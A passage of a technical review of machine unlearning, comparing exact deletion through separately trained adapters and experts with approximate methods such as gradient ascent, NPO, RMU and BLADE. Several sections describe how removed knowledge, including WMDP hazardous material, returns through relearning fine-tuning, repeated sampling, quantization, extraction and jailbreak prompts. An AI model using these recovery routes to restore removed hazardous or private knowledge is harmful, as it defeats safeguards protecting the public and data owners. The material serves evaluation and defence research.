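In tests, MUNKEY came close to matching a model retrained without the removed data. Each unlearned model was compared with a retrained one on four measures: accuracy on new, retained and removed images, and the success of a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether an image was in its training data. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was removed, the average difference was 0.56 points for MUNKEY and 2.71 for the best competing method. With the memory switched off, the attack on the classifier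 did about as well as guessing. This is good evidence that the classifier retains little that this attack can detect. MUNKEY would not satisfy a contract that forbids keeping any weights trained on the data, because the lab would still have the classifier.

Tavory and colleagues remove single records exactly by storing most of what the model learns as sums and counts. They first use a small random part of the data, 0.5% in the main experiments, to train a simple predictor and a rule that sorts similar inputs into bins. Both then stay frozen. For each bin, the system records the number of examples and the total of the predictor's errors on them, and it uses the average error to correct later predictions. For example, if a bin holds four examples whose errors add up to 2.0, the correction is 0.5. Removing an example with an error of 0.8 leaves three examples and a total of 1.2, so the correction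 becomes 0.4. Building the bin from only those three examples gives the same figures. The real system uses several levels of bins, but it also removes examples by subtraction.

If the withdrawn example belongs to the 0.5%, the system has to be rebuilt. Even with rebuilding time averaged in, the expected time for a removal from a collection of 1.4 million online comments was 0.2 seconds, compared with 109 seconds for SISA. Tavory and colleagues also deleted half of ImageNet's training labels (640,000), and the predictions were bit-identical to those of a system whose bins they had refilled without those labels.

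Those fast results come from a version that removes only an example's label, the answer the model should learn to give. Every input helped train the rule that sorts inputs into bins, so the removed example's input still influences the model. A second version can remove the input too, because only the 0.5% shapes its sorting rule, but it is less accurate. For the lab, the label might be the outcome of an experiment and the input its description. The first version could be enough for a partner that wants to withdraw only its results, but removing its documents would require the second.

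However, the method is hard to extend to the lab's agents. It makes one prediction from a fixed set of answers, and it worked best when that set was small. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it was 15.6 percentage points less accurate than SISA. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and nobody has shown how to store a project's knowledge as averages in bins.

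A language model can also use documents it wasn't trained on, if the operator puts them in the prompt. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024) study this as a form of exact unlearning in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, which ICML published in 2025 as *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*. The operator places a few solved examples from a collection before each question. No weights change, so there is nothing to retrain.

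Dropping the withdrawn example from the prompt is not always enough, because it may have influenced which other examples the operator chose. Good selection methods sort the whole collection into clusters and take the example nearest the centre of each. Removing one example can shift the centres and change which examples are chosen. Muresanu and colleagues' method, ERASE, rounds the centres to a coarse grid, so most removals do not move them. When a removal does move them, the operator repeats the clustering. As a result, the average computation per removal does not depend on the size of the collection or the model.

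Longer prompts increase the compute needed for every query. On a set of questions about sports, Muresanu and colleagues put the average compute for retraining a fine-tuned model after a withdrawal at 71 trillion arithmetic operations, while removal from the prompt takes almost none. But a query takes 20.7 billion operations with two examples in the prompt and 7.0 billion without them. The extra 13.7 billion operations per query add up to one retraining after about 5,200 queries. Prompts therefore take less compute overall only if withdrawals arrive more often than once every 5,200 queries. The lab's agents might run that many queries in an hour and see a withdrawal once a year, in which case fine-tuning and retraining would take less.

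Prompts can also hold much less material than adapters. ERASE puts two to four short examples in a prompt, whereas each adapter in AdapterSwap covered more than 50 million tokens on average. The lab could use prompts for a few especially sensitive documents that it expects to lose, and an adapter for the rest of the project.

### FlexOlmo and the price of separation

Dividing knowledge into parts that never train together has a drawback even if nobody withdraws anything. FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, provides a good measure of this drawback. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built it for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer has several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token.

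Unlike an ordinary mixture of experts, FlexOlmo trains its experts separately. Each data owner adds one expert to a frozen public model and trains only that expert and its router row on the owner's data. The public model's expert stays active during this training, so each new expert learns to work alongside it. An operator can then join the experts without further training, and can leave one out by dropping its weights and router row. Because the public model is frozen and the owners train separately, FlexOlmo meets the main conditions for exact deletion, with experts in place of adapters.

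An optional step weakens the guarantee. Shi and colleagues trained a classifier for each closed collection to find similar public documents, then tuned all the router rows together on those documents. The rows that remain after a removal were therefore tuned on documents chosen partly using the removed data. In a version with four experts, skipping this step lowered the average score over 24 tasks only from 47.8 to 46.7, a drop that a lab needing exact deletion would probably accept.

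Shi and colleagues tested removal by leaving out the news expert, which lowered the model's score for writing news and barely affected unrelated tasks. They had also filtered news articles out of the public training text, which avoids much of AdapterSwap's problem with pages that the base model may already have seen. Even so, the public model alone scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full system, so most of the ability to write news evidently came from other text.

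The FlexOlmo paper also measured how much text an attacker could extract. Each model was given the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, and a document counted as extracted if any of ten attempts came close to the original. The rate was 1.6% for a separate model trained on the collection, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, and 0.1% for the public model, which had never trained on those documents. An extraction test would therefore be a weak check on deletion, since more than 99% of the documents are not extracted even when the expert is present.

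To measure how much separate training lowers performance, Shi and colleagues trained an ordinary mixture of experts on all the data together. It averaged 51.5, compared with 47.8 for the four-expert FlexOlmo. The gap was widest on programming (27.0 against 17.3) and on a set of difficult reasoning problems (54.4 against 47.1). But the joint model used twice as much computation. With equal computation and half the data, it averaged 46.3, slightly below FlexOlmo. Separate training therefore need not lower scores when computation is fixed, but joint training can make better use of additional computation.

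A lab's research projects might lose more than these averages suggest. If one project produces a better way to select training data and another a better optimizer, the most valuable result may be how the two interact. Neither adapter can learn that from its own documents. Activating both adapters for one query is a poor substitute, at least with simple averaging. Fleshman and colleagues started all their adapters from the same random seed, which earlier work had found necessary for mixing. Mistral's perplexity still rose from 1.9 with one adapter to 34.8 with two and 43.0 with three. Each of their test pages belonged to a single site, so mixing could help little there, and they cite other work in which it helped with text from outside every adapter's domain. The lab could instead train a joint adapter on both projects' documents, but would have to delete it when either project closed.

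Keeping adapters separate also protects older knowledge from later training. In another experiment, Fleshman and colleagues trained Falcon on a year of news, month by month. When they kept updating the same weights, the model grew steadily worse at predicting articles from the first month. When they trained a separate adapter for each month, performance on the first month never changed. It was also better than the performance of a single adapter retrained on all the months so far, probably because one adapter has limited capacity.

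Adding parts takes more storage and makes routing harder. FlexOlmo's seven extra experts, at about 4.3 billion parameters each, turn a 7-billion-parameter model into one with 37 billion, of which 20 billion are active for each token. LoRA adapters are far smaller, so for the lab the harder problem is choosing the right one. AdapterSwap's retriever picked the wrong adapter for roughly a fifth to a third of queries, even though it had only 21 very different websites to tell apart. Hundreds of shards from similar research projects would be harder to distinguish. The retriever also learned from samples of every site, so after deleting a site's adapter, the lab has to refit the retriever without that site's samples.

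## How approximate unlearning works and how much knowledge it leaves

A lab that has trained all its projects into one set of weights has no adapter to delete when a project closes. If retraining costs too much, the lab can train the model a little further with a loss function that penalises it for predicting the project's text. The model then usually stops answering questions about the project. In many published tests, however, brief further training restores the answers, sometimes even when it uses none of the forgotten data.

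### The loss functions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, set out the formulas for several common methods. Write π_θ(x) for the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to a text x, and E_F and E_R for averages over the forget set F and the retain set R. Gradient ascent minimises

L_GA = E_F[log π_θ(x)]

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed, so each step makes the forget set less probable. The loss falls by the same amount every time a text's probability halves, so it has no lower limit, and training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) ran gradient ascent on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. After the model had unlearned 1% of the authors, its score on the material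 it was supposed to keep was still 0.596. The score fell to 0.008 when the model unlearned 5% of the authors, and to zero when it unlearned 10%.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = E_F[log π_θ(x)] − λ E_R[log π_θ(x)]

The constant λ sets how strongly the method protects retained text. The retain term repairs some of the damage, but the forget term still has no lower limit.

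Negative preference optimization, or NPO, makes the pressure fade as the model forgets. It compares the current probability with π₀(x), the probability under the original model:

L_NPO = −(2/β) E_F[log σ(−β log(π_θ(x)/π₀(x)))]

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. If r is the ratio π_θ(x)/π₀(x), the gradient of the loss is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r is 1. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it falls to 0.67 once the text has become a thousand times less probable and to 0.18 once it is ten billion times less probable. NPO therefore tends to ruin a model more slowly than gradient ascent.

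Representation misdirection, or RMU, acts on the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities. Write h(t) for the hidden state at token t, which is the vector of numbers that one layer passes to the next. RMU picks a random direction u and a strength c, and minimises

L_RMU = E_F[Σ_t ‖h(t) − c·u‖²]

When a prompt touches the forbidden topic, the later layers receive something close to a fixed random vector and can't produce a sensible answer. Another loss term penalises changes to the hidden states on retained text.

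None of these losses includes the reference model, so a model can reach a low loss without resembling one that never saw the data. BLADE, a newer method, is an example. Its loss raises the model's uncertainty about each token of the forget set until it reaches 70% of the maximum. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is the uncertainty of choosing among about 3,800 equally likely tokens. A model that had never read about a fictitious author would produce a fluent wrong guess, whereas a model treated with BLADE sometimes produces strings that are not words. On TOFU with the one-billion-parameter model, BLADE's combined score for forgetting and retention is about 0.80, compared with about 0.67 for the retrained reference model. A score that ranks a method above the reference model rewards suppression, a fault that Yoon, Jun and No find in much current practice.

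### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning methods come with a proof that they meet the (ε, δ) bound based on differential privacy. When ε and δ are small, an observer who sees the final weights can hardly tell whether unlearning or retraining produced them.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues developed the approach in 2020 for simple models such as logistic regression, whose training loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, θ\*. Removing a record z changes the bowl slightly and moves its lowest point. The developer estimates the new point with one step of Newton's method:

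θ′ = θ\* + H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ\*)

Here ∇ℓ(z, θ\*) is the gradient of the record's loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the step lands on the new lowest point. Otherwise it misses by a small distance, which the proof bounds by some Δ.

Random noise can then hide the difference between the unlearned and retrained weights. One standard method, valid for ε below 1, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε to every weight, both after unlearning and after retraining. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7Δ.

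Nearly every part of this argument fails for large language models. Their loss has many low points, and developers stop training before the model reaches any of them, so nobody can show that a Newton step ends within a useful distance of the retrained weights. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 billion billion entries. Some methods, such as the one in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024), avoid computing this matrix, but the noise is a separate problem. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, so at σ = 9.7Δ the noise added to a 7-billion-weight model would be about 800,000 times as long as Δ. Unless Δ is extremely small, that much noise would destroy the model. Δ also grows with the number of records removed at once, and closing a project may mean removing thousands.

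### Unlearning adapters

Some approximate methods also use adapters, and it is dangerous to confuse these with a compartment's adapter, which holds knowledge that the base model lacks. An "unlearning adapter" suppresses knowledge that is in the base model, so deleting it brings the knowledge back.

For example, Wang, Liu and colleagues (November 2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, insert a matrix U after the feed-forward part of selected layers, so that the hidden state h becomes Uh. U starts as the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, and the method alters only U. To protect other knowledge, it uses a null-space projection, which restricts the change ΔU to directions that retained text hardly uses. The aim is ΔU·H_R ≈ 0, where the columns of H_R are hidden states from retained text.

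The correction works fairly well while it is in place. On TOFU, with 1% of the authors to forget, the adapter reduced the overlap between the small model Phi-1.5B's answers and the true ones from 0.95 to 0.32. The retrained model's overlap was 0.44, so the adapter suppressed more than retraining would have removed. On WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge where guessing scores 25%, the adapter lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 64% to 37%. It also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, from 61% to 49%.

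If the closed project's hidden states lie entirely in directions that retained text also uses, no change to U that the projection permits can affect them. This limit would matter to a lab with several similar projects.

The frozen base model still contains everything it did before. Wang and colleagues state that removing the adapter restores the original computation. BLADE also trains only LoRA weights, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues see a practical benefit in being able to switch them off, which leaves the original model intact for debugging and rollback. This helps a developer who made a mistake, but the method is unsuitable for a partner whose contract requires deletion, because the lab still has the original weights. A lab that uses some adapters to store knowledge and others to suppress it should record which is which, since an administrator told to "delete the project's adapter" could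 otherwise undo an unlearning.

### Testing whether the knowledge is still in the weights

Even when a method changes the base weights, a model with low test scores may still retain the knowledge. A relearning test checks for this by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model and testing it again. Recovery is hard to distinguish from new learning, because any model will learn the knowledge if the fine-tuning data contain it.

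Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts using gradient difference, RMU or training on incorrect answers, each tuned so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested them on the remaining 157. Learning the year of one event doesn't teach a model the year of another, so any improvement on the remaining questions must come from knowledge still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

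That figure overstates the share of knowledge recovered, because some correct answers are guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned model recovers to 88% of that, or 52.8%. Guessing alone would score 25%, and after subtracting that from both scores, the recovered share is about 79%. The result also may not apply to a lab's projects. Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning removes facts more thoroughly when the model learned them in a later round of fine-tuning, which is how project documents would usually enter a model.

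Under their definition, information about a question has left the weights only if a different answer would not have predictably changed the unlearned weights. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had unlearned the date would have the same weights, apart from random variation in training. Deleting a compartment's adapter meets this definition for any fact that appears only in that compartment's documents.

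### Tuning on retained data alone

The most direct comparison with a true reference model comes from image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) gave unlearned and retrained classifiers the same further training and compared what each could then recognise.

The main experiment used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The forget set was 500 airplane pictures, one-tenth of the class, chosen because they were atypical. A classifier recognises an ordinary airplane whether or not that picture was in its training data, so ordinary pictures can't show whether unlearning worked. The original model had learned the atypical pictures, while a model retrained without them identified slightly fewer than half.

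After unlearning, several methods also brought accuracy on the forget set down to about 50%, which looked like success. Siddiqui and colleagues then tuned each model for ten passes over the retain set alone. The retrained model stayed at almost exactly the same accuracy. For three of the unlearning methods, accuracy jumped to nearly 100%:

- SCRUB, which makes the model's outputs on the forget set differ from the original model's while keeping its other outputs the same.
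- Circuit Breakers, which turns the internal representations of the forget set away from their original directions, much as RMU does.
- Random relabelling, which trains the model on random labels for the forget set.

The tuning data contained none of the 500 images, so tuning could not have taught the models to recognise them. Extra training on the other 49,500 images does not explain the rise either, because the retrained model had the same extra training and did not improve. The knowledge that came back must have been left over from the original training.

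A second version of the experiment tested whether tuning had just made the unlearned models more likely to label any odd picture an airplane. It spread the 500 atypical pictures over all ten classes. The retrained model's accuracy on them was still very low, while many unlearned models again approached 100%. Tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, gave similar results.

Somewhat less of the forgotten material returned when the researchers tuned the models on images they had never seen instead of the retain set. Images from the original training seem to be better at reviving what a model learned alongside them. This is a problem for the lab, which routinely continues training on documents from its other projects. If the lab had unlearned project k from a shared model, this training could unintentionally restore the model's knowledge of it.

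Deleting an adapter avoids the risk that later tuning will revive the removed knowledge, because an exact deletion leaves none behind. Siddiqui and colleagues did not test adapters, but the model that remains after an exact deletion corresponds to the classifier they retrained without the removed data.

A membership inference attack, a standard privacy test, would not have revealed the problem. It succeeded 51.6% of the time against SCRUB, 55.0% against Circuit Breakers and 52.2% against the retrained model, compared with 50% for guessing. This was a simple version of the attack, and a more elaborate one might detect more.

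Approximate unlearning saved little time in these experiments. Training the original classifier took about three hours, and each unlearning method took about two and a half because it ran for 100 passes over the data. With fewer passes, some methods removed almost no knowledge. Tuning on retained data with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, left accuracy on the forget set at 94.5% after ten passes and 41.8% after all 100.

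Siddiqui and colleagues found a possible explanation in the weights: the methods that failed had moved them least from their original values. They also tested mixtures of the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original model and the retrained one, but not between the original model and the one that SCRUB produced. SCRUB had apparently made only a small change to the original solution, and a little tuning was enough to reverse it.

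### Relearning in language models

Language models show a similar effect, though without such a clean comparison. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (ICLR 2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that sentence structure matters more than topic in determining which harmless texts bring forgotten answers back. The common view had been that texts on the same topic are the most dangerous.

The researchers took a Llama-2-7B model trained on all of TOFU's 200 authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then tested whether fine-tuning would make the model give those ten authors' full names again when asked. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for full names with the same wording as the test questions, but about authors the model was allowed to remember. The second set was about twice as similar to the test questions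 (0.45 compared with 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1), based on the number of character changes needed to turn one sentence into another.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the other facts about the same authors recovered no names, while fine-tuning on the similarly worded questions recovered them within a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but fine-tuning on the similarly worded questions restored them completely.

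Research projects in one lab often share templates for weekly reports, experiment logs and result summaries. If the findings carry over, training on another team's report could revive the closed project's results because the two reports have the same layout, even if their subjects are unrelated. Yoon, Hong and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the forget set into many forms before unlearning. In their experiments, this reduced recovery and did less damage to the rest of the model.

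A model can also resist relearning for bad reasons. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026), Ataee and Triantafillou examined 12 unlearning methods on four language models. They measured how strongly the loss on a text responds to a small change in each weight, and compared the pattern before and after unlearning. They did this for the forget set, neighbouring material in the same field, and general text.

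On Llama-3.1-8B with the WMDP benchmark, RMU was the only one of the 12 methods that changed the pattern more for the forget set than for neighbouring material without also disrupting general text. The margin was narrow, with changes of 7.1% for hazardous material and 6.0% for harmless material in the same fields, compared with 0.2% for general text. For the lab, the neighbouring material would be its other projects, which it wants to keep.

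The same paper then applied a relearning attack with a fixed budget:

| Methods | State after unlearning | Accuracy regained on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | Almost unchanged | Less than 1 percentage point |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | Changed, but still working on general text | 6 to 30 points |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU | Badly damaged on general text | 0 to 1 point |

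After RMU the model regained 27 points, and after Adaptive-RMU it regained 30. The methods in the top row had removed no knowledge, so there was none to regain, and those in the bottom row had ruined the model. If an organisation reports only a low recovery figure, the unlearning may therefore have failed or made the model useless. A method's group can also depend on the model, since RMU had almost no effect on the larger Qwen3-32B.

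BLADE's own relearning results, from August 2026, are harder to interpret. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models for one pass over the forget set, and BLADE's combined score fell by 69% on average, compared with 61% for its strongest competitor. But the fine-tuning data contained the forgotten answers, so a model that had never seen them would have learned some of them too. The test also used a single random seed and had no retrained model for comparison. It shows that BLADE gives little lasting protection against someone who has both the weights and the data, but not how much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

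### Repeated sampling and quantization

Knowledge can also reappear without any further training. Many tests ask each question once and take the model's most likely answer, which misses knowledge that appears only in occasional samples. If each sampled answer reveals a secret with probability p, then at least one of k independent answers reveals it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each answer has a 1% chance of leaking the removed knowledge, the chance that at least one of 100 independent answers leaks it is 63%. The measure leak@k, presented at ICML in 2026, scores how much leaks when a user draws k answers from an unlearned model. It suits research agents because an agent may attempt the same problem hundreds of times and keep the attempt that works.

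Results from repeated sampling, like those from relearning, need to be compared with a reference model's. If a base model that was never trained on the project finds its method in 4% of attempts, it has a 98% chance of finding it at least once in 100 attempts. A high chance of success over many samples is therefore evidence of leftover knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the reference model's chance over the same number of samples.

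Quantization can also restore unlearned knowledge. Operators often quantize a model to save memory, storing each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest value on a coarse grid. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, for example, a grid with steps of 0.1 would round both values to 0.3, undoing the change. Siddiqui and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who found that quantization alone was enough to recover unlearned knowledge from language models.

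Their own image classifiers did not have this weakness. When the researchers reduced the number of bits, accuracy on the forget set did not change until the whole model collapsed at around eight bits. They suspect that language models are more vulnerable because unlearning spreads its effect over billions of weights and changes each one very little. If so, larger changes during unlearning should help. Zhang and colleagues proposed a higher learning rate for this reason, a precaution that exact deletion does not need.

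### Making relearning harder

If relearning succeeds because the weights stayed close to their original values, one remedy is to move them further. Siddiqui and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, including Weight Distortion, which adds random noise to every weight and then tunes the model on retained data, and Weight Dist Reg, which adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original weights. They tested both on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, again with atypical pictures as the forget set. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after tuning on retained data alone.

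| Model | Forget set, before | Forget set, after | New images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 67.5 | 63.5 | 86.4 |
| SCRUB | 85.7 | 93.4 | 86.5 |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0 | 78.9 | 84.7 |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4 | 73.9 | 84.3 |

Both methods end much closer to the retrained model than SCRUB does, but neither matches it, and both are slightly worse on new images. Accuracy on new images fell further on CIFAR-10. After one pass of unlearning with Weight Distortion, tuning on retained data raised accuracy on the forget set from 43.5% to only 61.1%. Accuracy on new images was then 90.1%, compared with 93.7% for a model that had received one pass of mild weight decay and had forgotten nothing. In the study, the methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest accuracy on new images.

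The settings also need care. With the same settings, Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning well on ResNet-18 but not on ResNet-34, a network twice the size.

Adding noise to the weights removes information indiscriminately, and tuning on retained data then rebuilds the part worth keeping. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes this further by repeatedly mixing the trained weights with freshly drawn random ones. After enough repetitions, the weights are statistically the same as those of an untrained network. All the learned information would then be gone, and repairing the model would amount to retraining it. The approach saves computation only if the developer stops earlier, while the weights still hold some of the old information.

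Xiao and colleagues propose a more selective change for language models. Hidden states vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which many different texts share, and only slightly along a large number of minor ones. They found that standard unlearning mainly moves the hidden states along the dominant directions and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of this movement. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along direction k is approximately

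1 − exp(−c·v_k·T)

where v_k is the variance of the hidden states along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If an attack reverses 95% of the change along a direction with variance 100, it reverses only 3% along one with variance 1. Their method, minor-component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the hidden states before computing the forget loss.

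The test used Llama-3.1-8B and the design that Deeb and Roger introduced, which fine-tunes the model on 80% of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest. MCU works on top of other methods. MLP Breaking changes the direction of the feed-forward layers' outputs on the forget set, and CIR filters dominant directions out of the training gradients. The table gives accuracy on questions about cyberattacks, in percent. The original model scored 57.6.

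| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The combination in the last row is a large improvement over earlier methods. After the attack, the model scores only about seven points above guessing, and its MMLU score barely changed (64.7, down from 65.1). Much of the gain comes from CIR, however, since adding MCU to RMU without CIR lowered accuracy after relearning only from 54.6 to 53.9. The score of 20.2 is also suspicious. A model that knew nothing would score about 25, so one that scores lower may be using what it knows to avoid the right answer.

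These results measure resistance to one kind of attack, and Xiao and colleagues left jailbreaks and quantization for future work. A defence that works in one setting can also fail in another. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which is meant to protect language models against thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When Siddiqui and colleagues added TAR to unlearned image classifiers, it gave no extra resistance to relearning. Another defence avoids the old weights by training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs, though those outputs can themselves carry information.

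### When the data were never separated

Much of what people want to remove from language models is in the shared model, not in an adapter that could be deleted. The hazardous biology covered by the WMDP benchmark is spread through the pretraining text, mixed with the ordinary biology that a useful model needs. A person who asks a company to erase their data may appear on hundreds of web pages that the base model has already learned from. The lab may have trained its research agents for a year before anyone thought of compartments. In these cases, the lab or company must either retrain the shared model, which may cost millions, or use approximate unlearning.

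Approximate unlearning therefore protects better against people who can only send prompts than against people who can fine-tune the model. Most users are in the first group, because fine-tuning requires the model's weights or a service that will train it on request. The better methods hold up well against prompts. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested two jailbreak prompts, which are instructions designed to get around a model's restraints, on TOFU. The prompts extracted forgotten answers from models treated with BLADE 2% to 3% of the time, compared with about 50% for the weakest method. A lab could reasonably accept this level of protection if it wants to stop its own staff from casually learning about a closed project. Relying on it before publishing the weights would be reckless, since anyone could then run the relearning attack.

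If the lab kept a checkpoint from before the project's documents entered training, it can also return to that checkpoint and repeat the later training without the documents. Approximate unlearning can lower the risk during the retraining. The lab would still have to destroy the old weights afterwards if it had promised to keep nothing trained on the documents.

Approximate methods are also useful inside a compartment. When a partner withdraws one document out of 3,000, the lab could unlearn it from the project's adapter immediately and retrain the adapter later. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran a related test on personal data that a model had learned through LoRA fine-tuning. The unlearning method BLADE lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the private text by 81%, from 0.665 to about 0.13, while a model retrained without that text scored 0.378. As on TOFU, the method suppressed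 more than retraining would have removed. But if the lab changes only the weights in the project's adapter, any leftover knowledge and any damage stay in that file, and deleting it when the project closes removes both.

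## Compartment knowledge in the shared base model and the router

Deleting adapter k doesn't change the parts of the system that all projects share. If the base model or the router that chooses between adapters learned from the project's documents, some knowledge of the project remains after the adapter is deleted.

### A contaminated base

Let C be the part of project k's text that reached the base model's training data. The lab believes its base is W₀ = f(D₀, s₀), but the base it really has is

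W₀′ = f(D₀ ∪ C, s₀)

The lab trained every adapter on this base, so each one is Δⱼ′ = g(W₀′, Dⱼ, sⱼ). Deleting adapter k leaves W₀′ and all the other Δⱼ′, whereas the reference system consists of W₀ and adapters trained on W₀. Every remaining file depends on C, so any of them may differ from the reference. Even an unrelated project's adapter is no longer exact, although it probably contains almost none of the secret.

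Adapter k also holds less than the lab assumes. Adapter training corrects the base model's prediction errors, so if the base already predicts a document well, the adapter has little left to learn from it. Suppose a clean base would correctly answer 5% of questions about the project, the contaminated base answers 60%, and the contaminated base with adapter k answers 95%. Deleting the adapter lowers the score from 95% to 60%. A lab that only compares scores before and after deletion may count this 35-point drop as success, although the score is still 55 points above the clean base's.

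The simplest way for C to enter the base model is through the pretraining corpus, for example when somebody adds the company's internal wiki to it. Updates on logs are easier to overlook. Access rules may restrict project documents to those with permission, but the logs of the project's own agents contain quotations from those documents. One round of base training on everybody's pooled logs puts the quotations into W₀, and so into every later version of the base. Merging an adapter into the base, or training the base on an adapter's outputs, breaks the guarantee in the same way.

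Starting one adapter from another does less harm. If the lab starts adapter j from a copy of adapter k because their projects are similar, then Δⱼ = g(W₀, Δₖ, Dⱼ, sⱼ). The base is still clean, so after deleting adapter k, the lab has to retrain only adapter j and any adapters it later started from j.

### What a router keeps

The usual methods for choosing among adapters use the projects' documents. For AdapterSwap, Fleshman and colleagues used a pretrained encoder to turn held-out pages from all 21 websites into embeddings, each a vector of 768 numbers representing a page's meaning. They then used linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to compress the vectors to the few directions that best separated the sites, and a Gaussian mixture to model each site as a cloud of points in the compressed space. A query goes to the adapter whose cloud fits it best.

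After deleting adapter k, the lab can't just remove cloud k from the mixture. LDA chose the directions partly to distinguish project k from the others, so the whole compressed space depends on Dₖ. If the lab leaves the retriever unchanged, cloud k also remains and roughly indicates the project's subject. Someone able to run the retriever could enter guesses about the secret method and see which land near the center of cloud k. This would reveal more about the topic than about the results. Fleshman and colleagues didn't test for such a leak, so its size is unknown.

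Refitting the retriever takes little compute if the lab still has sample pages from the other projects. The lab could avoid refitting by compressing along directions computed only from public text, but routing would probably be less accurate. When Fleshman and colleagues replaced LDA with a method that ignores which site each page came from, the retriever found the right adapter for 45% to 53% of queries, compared with 69% to 81% with LDA.

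FlexOlmo's operator removes an expert's router row along with the expert, because the row summarises the owner's data. Shi and colleagues initialise it as the average embedding of some of the owner's documents. A lab that used the optional joint tuning has to restore the rows saved before that step, then repeat the tuning without the public documents chosen to resemble the removed collection. A row left behind after its expert is deleted may reveal more than the topic of the data. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) finds that, in jointly trained mixture-of-experts models, router vectors become coupled to their experts' weights.

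A router can also do without any trained parts of its own. Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *SEQR*, reject routers trained across protected collections because somebody with access to the router might extract information about the data. Their method sends an input x to the adapter that responds to it most strongly, as measured by the length of the vector BᵢAx. All the adapters share one random matrix A, which stays frozen, so sharing it breaks no condition for exact deletion. The lab factors each Bᵢ into QᵢRᵢ, where Qᵢ does not change the length of a vector and Rᵢ is a small square matrix. Then

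‖BᵢAx‖ = ‖RᵢAx‖

and the router needs only the small matrices. With 1,000 adapters of rank 8 on a layer 4,096 wide, routing takes about 64,000 operations, compared with 66 million for computing every adapter's full output. Freezing A cost almost no accuracy on average over ten tasks.

Deleting adapter k deletes Rₖ with it, but SEQR also stores a mean and a standard deviation for each adapter, estimated from that adapter's training data. The router uses them to rescale scores, because with a shared A some adapters respond strongly to every input. These two numbers can hold very little information about the data, but a lab that has promised to keep nothing derived from the data should delete them too.

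*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025), a system for company chatbots, also avoids training a router. It stores each adapter with embeddings of the documents the adapter was trained on. It compares a query with these embeddings, selects adapters that the user is allowed to access, and weights their answers by similarity. Permissions keep the adapters well separated while a project is open, but the embeddings left after it closes hold much more information than a cloud or an average would, because they describe individual documents.

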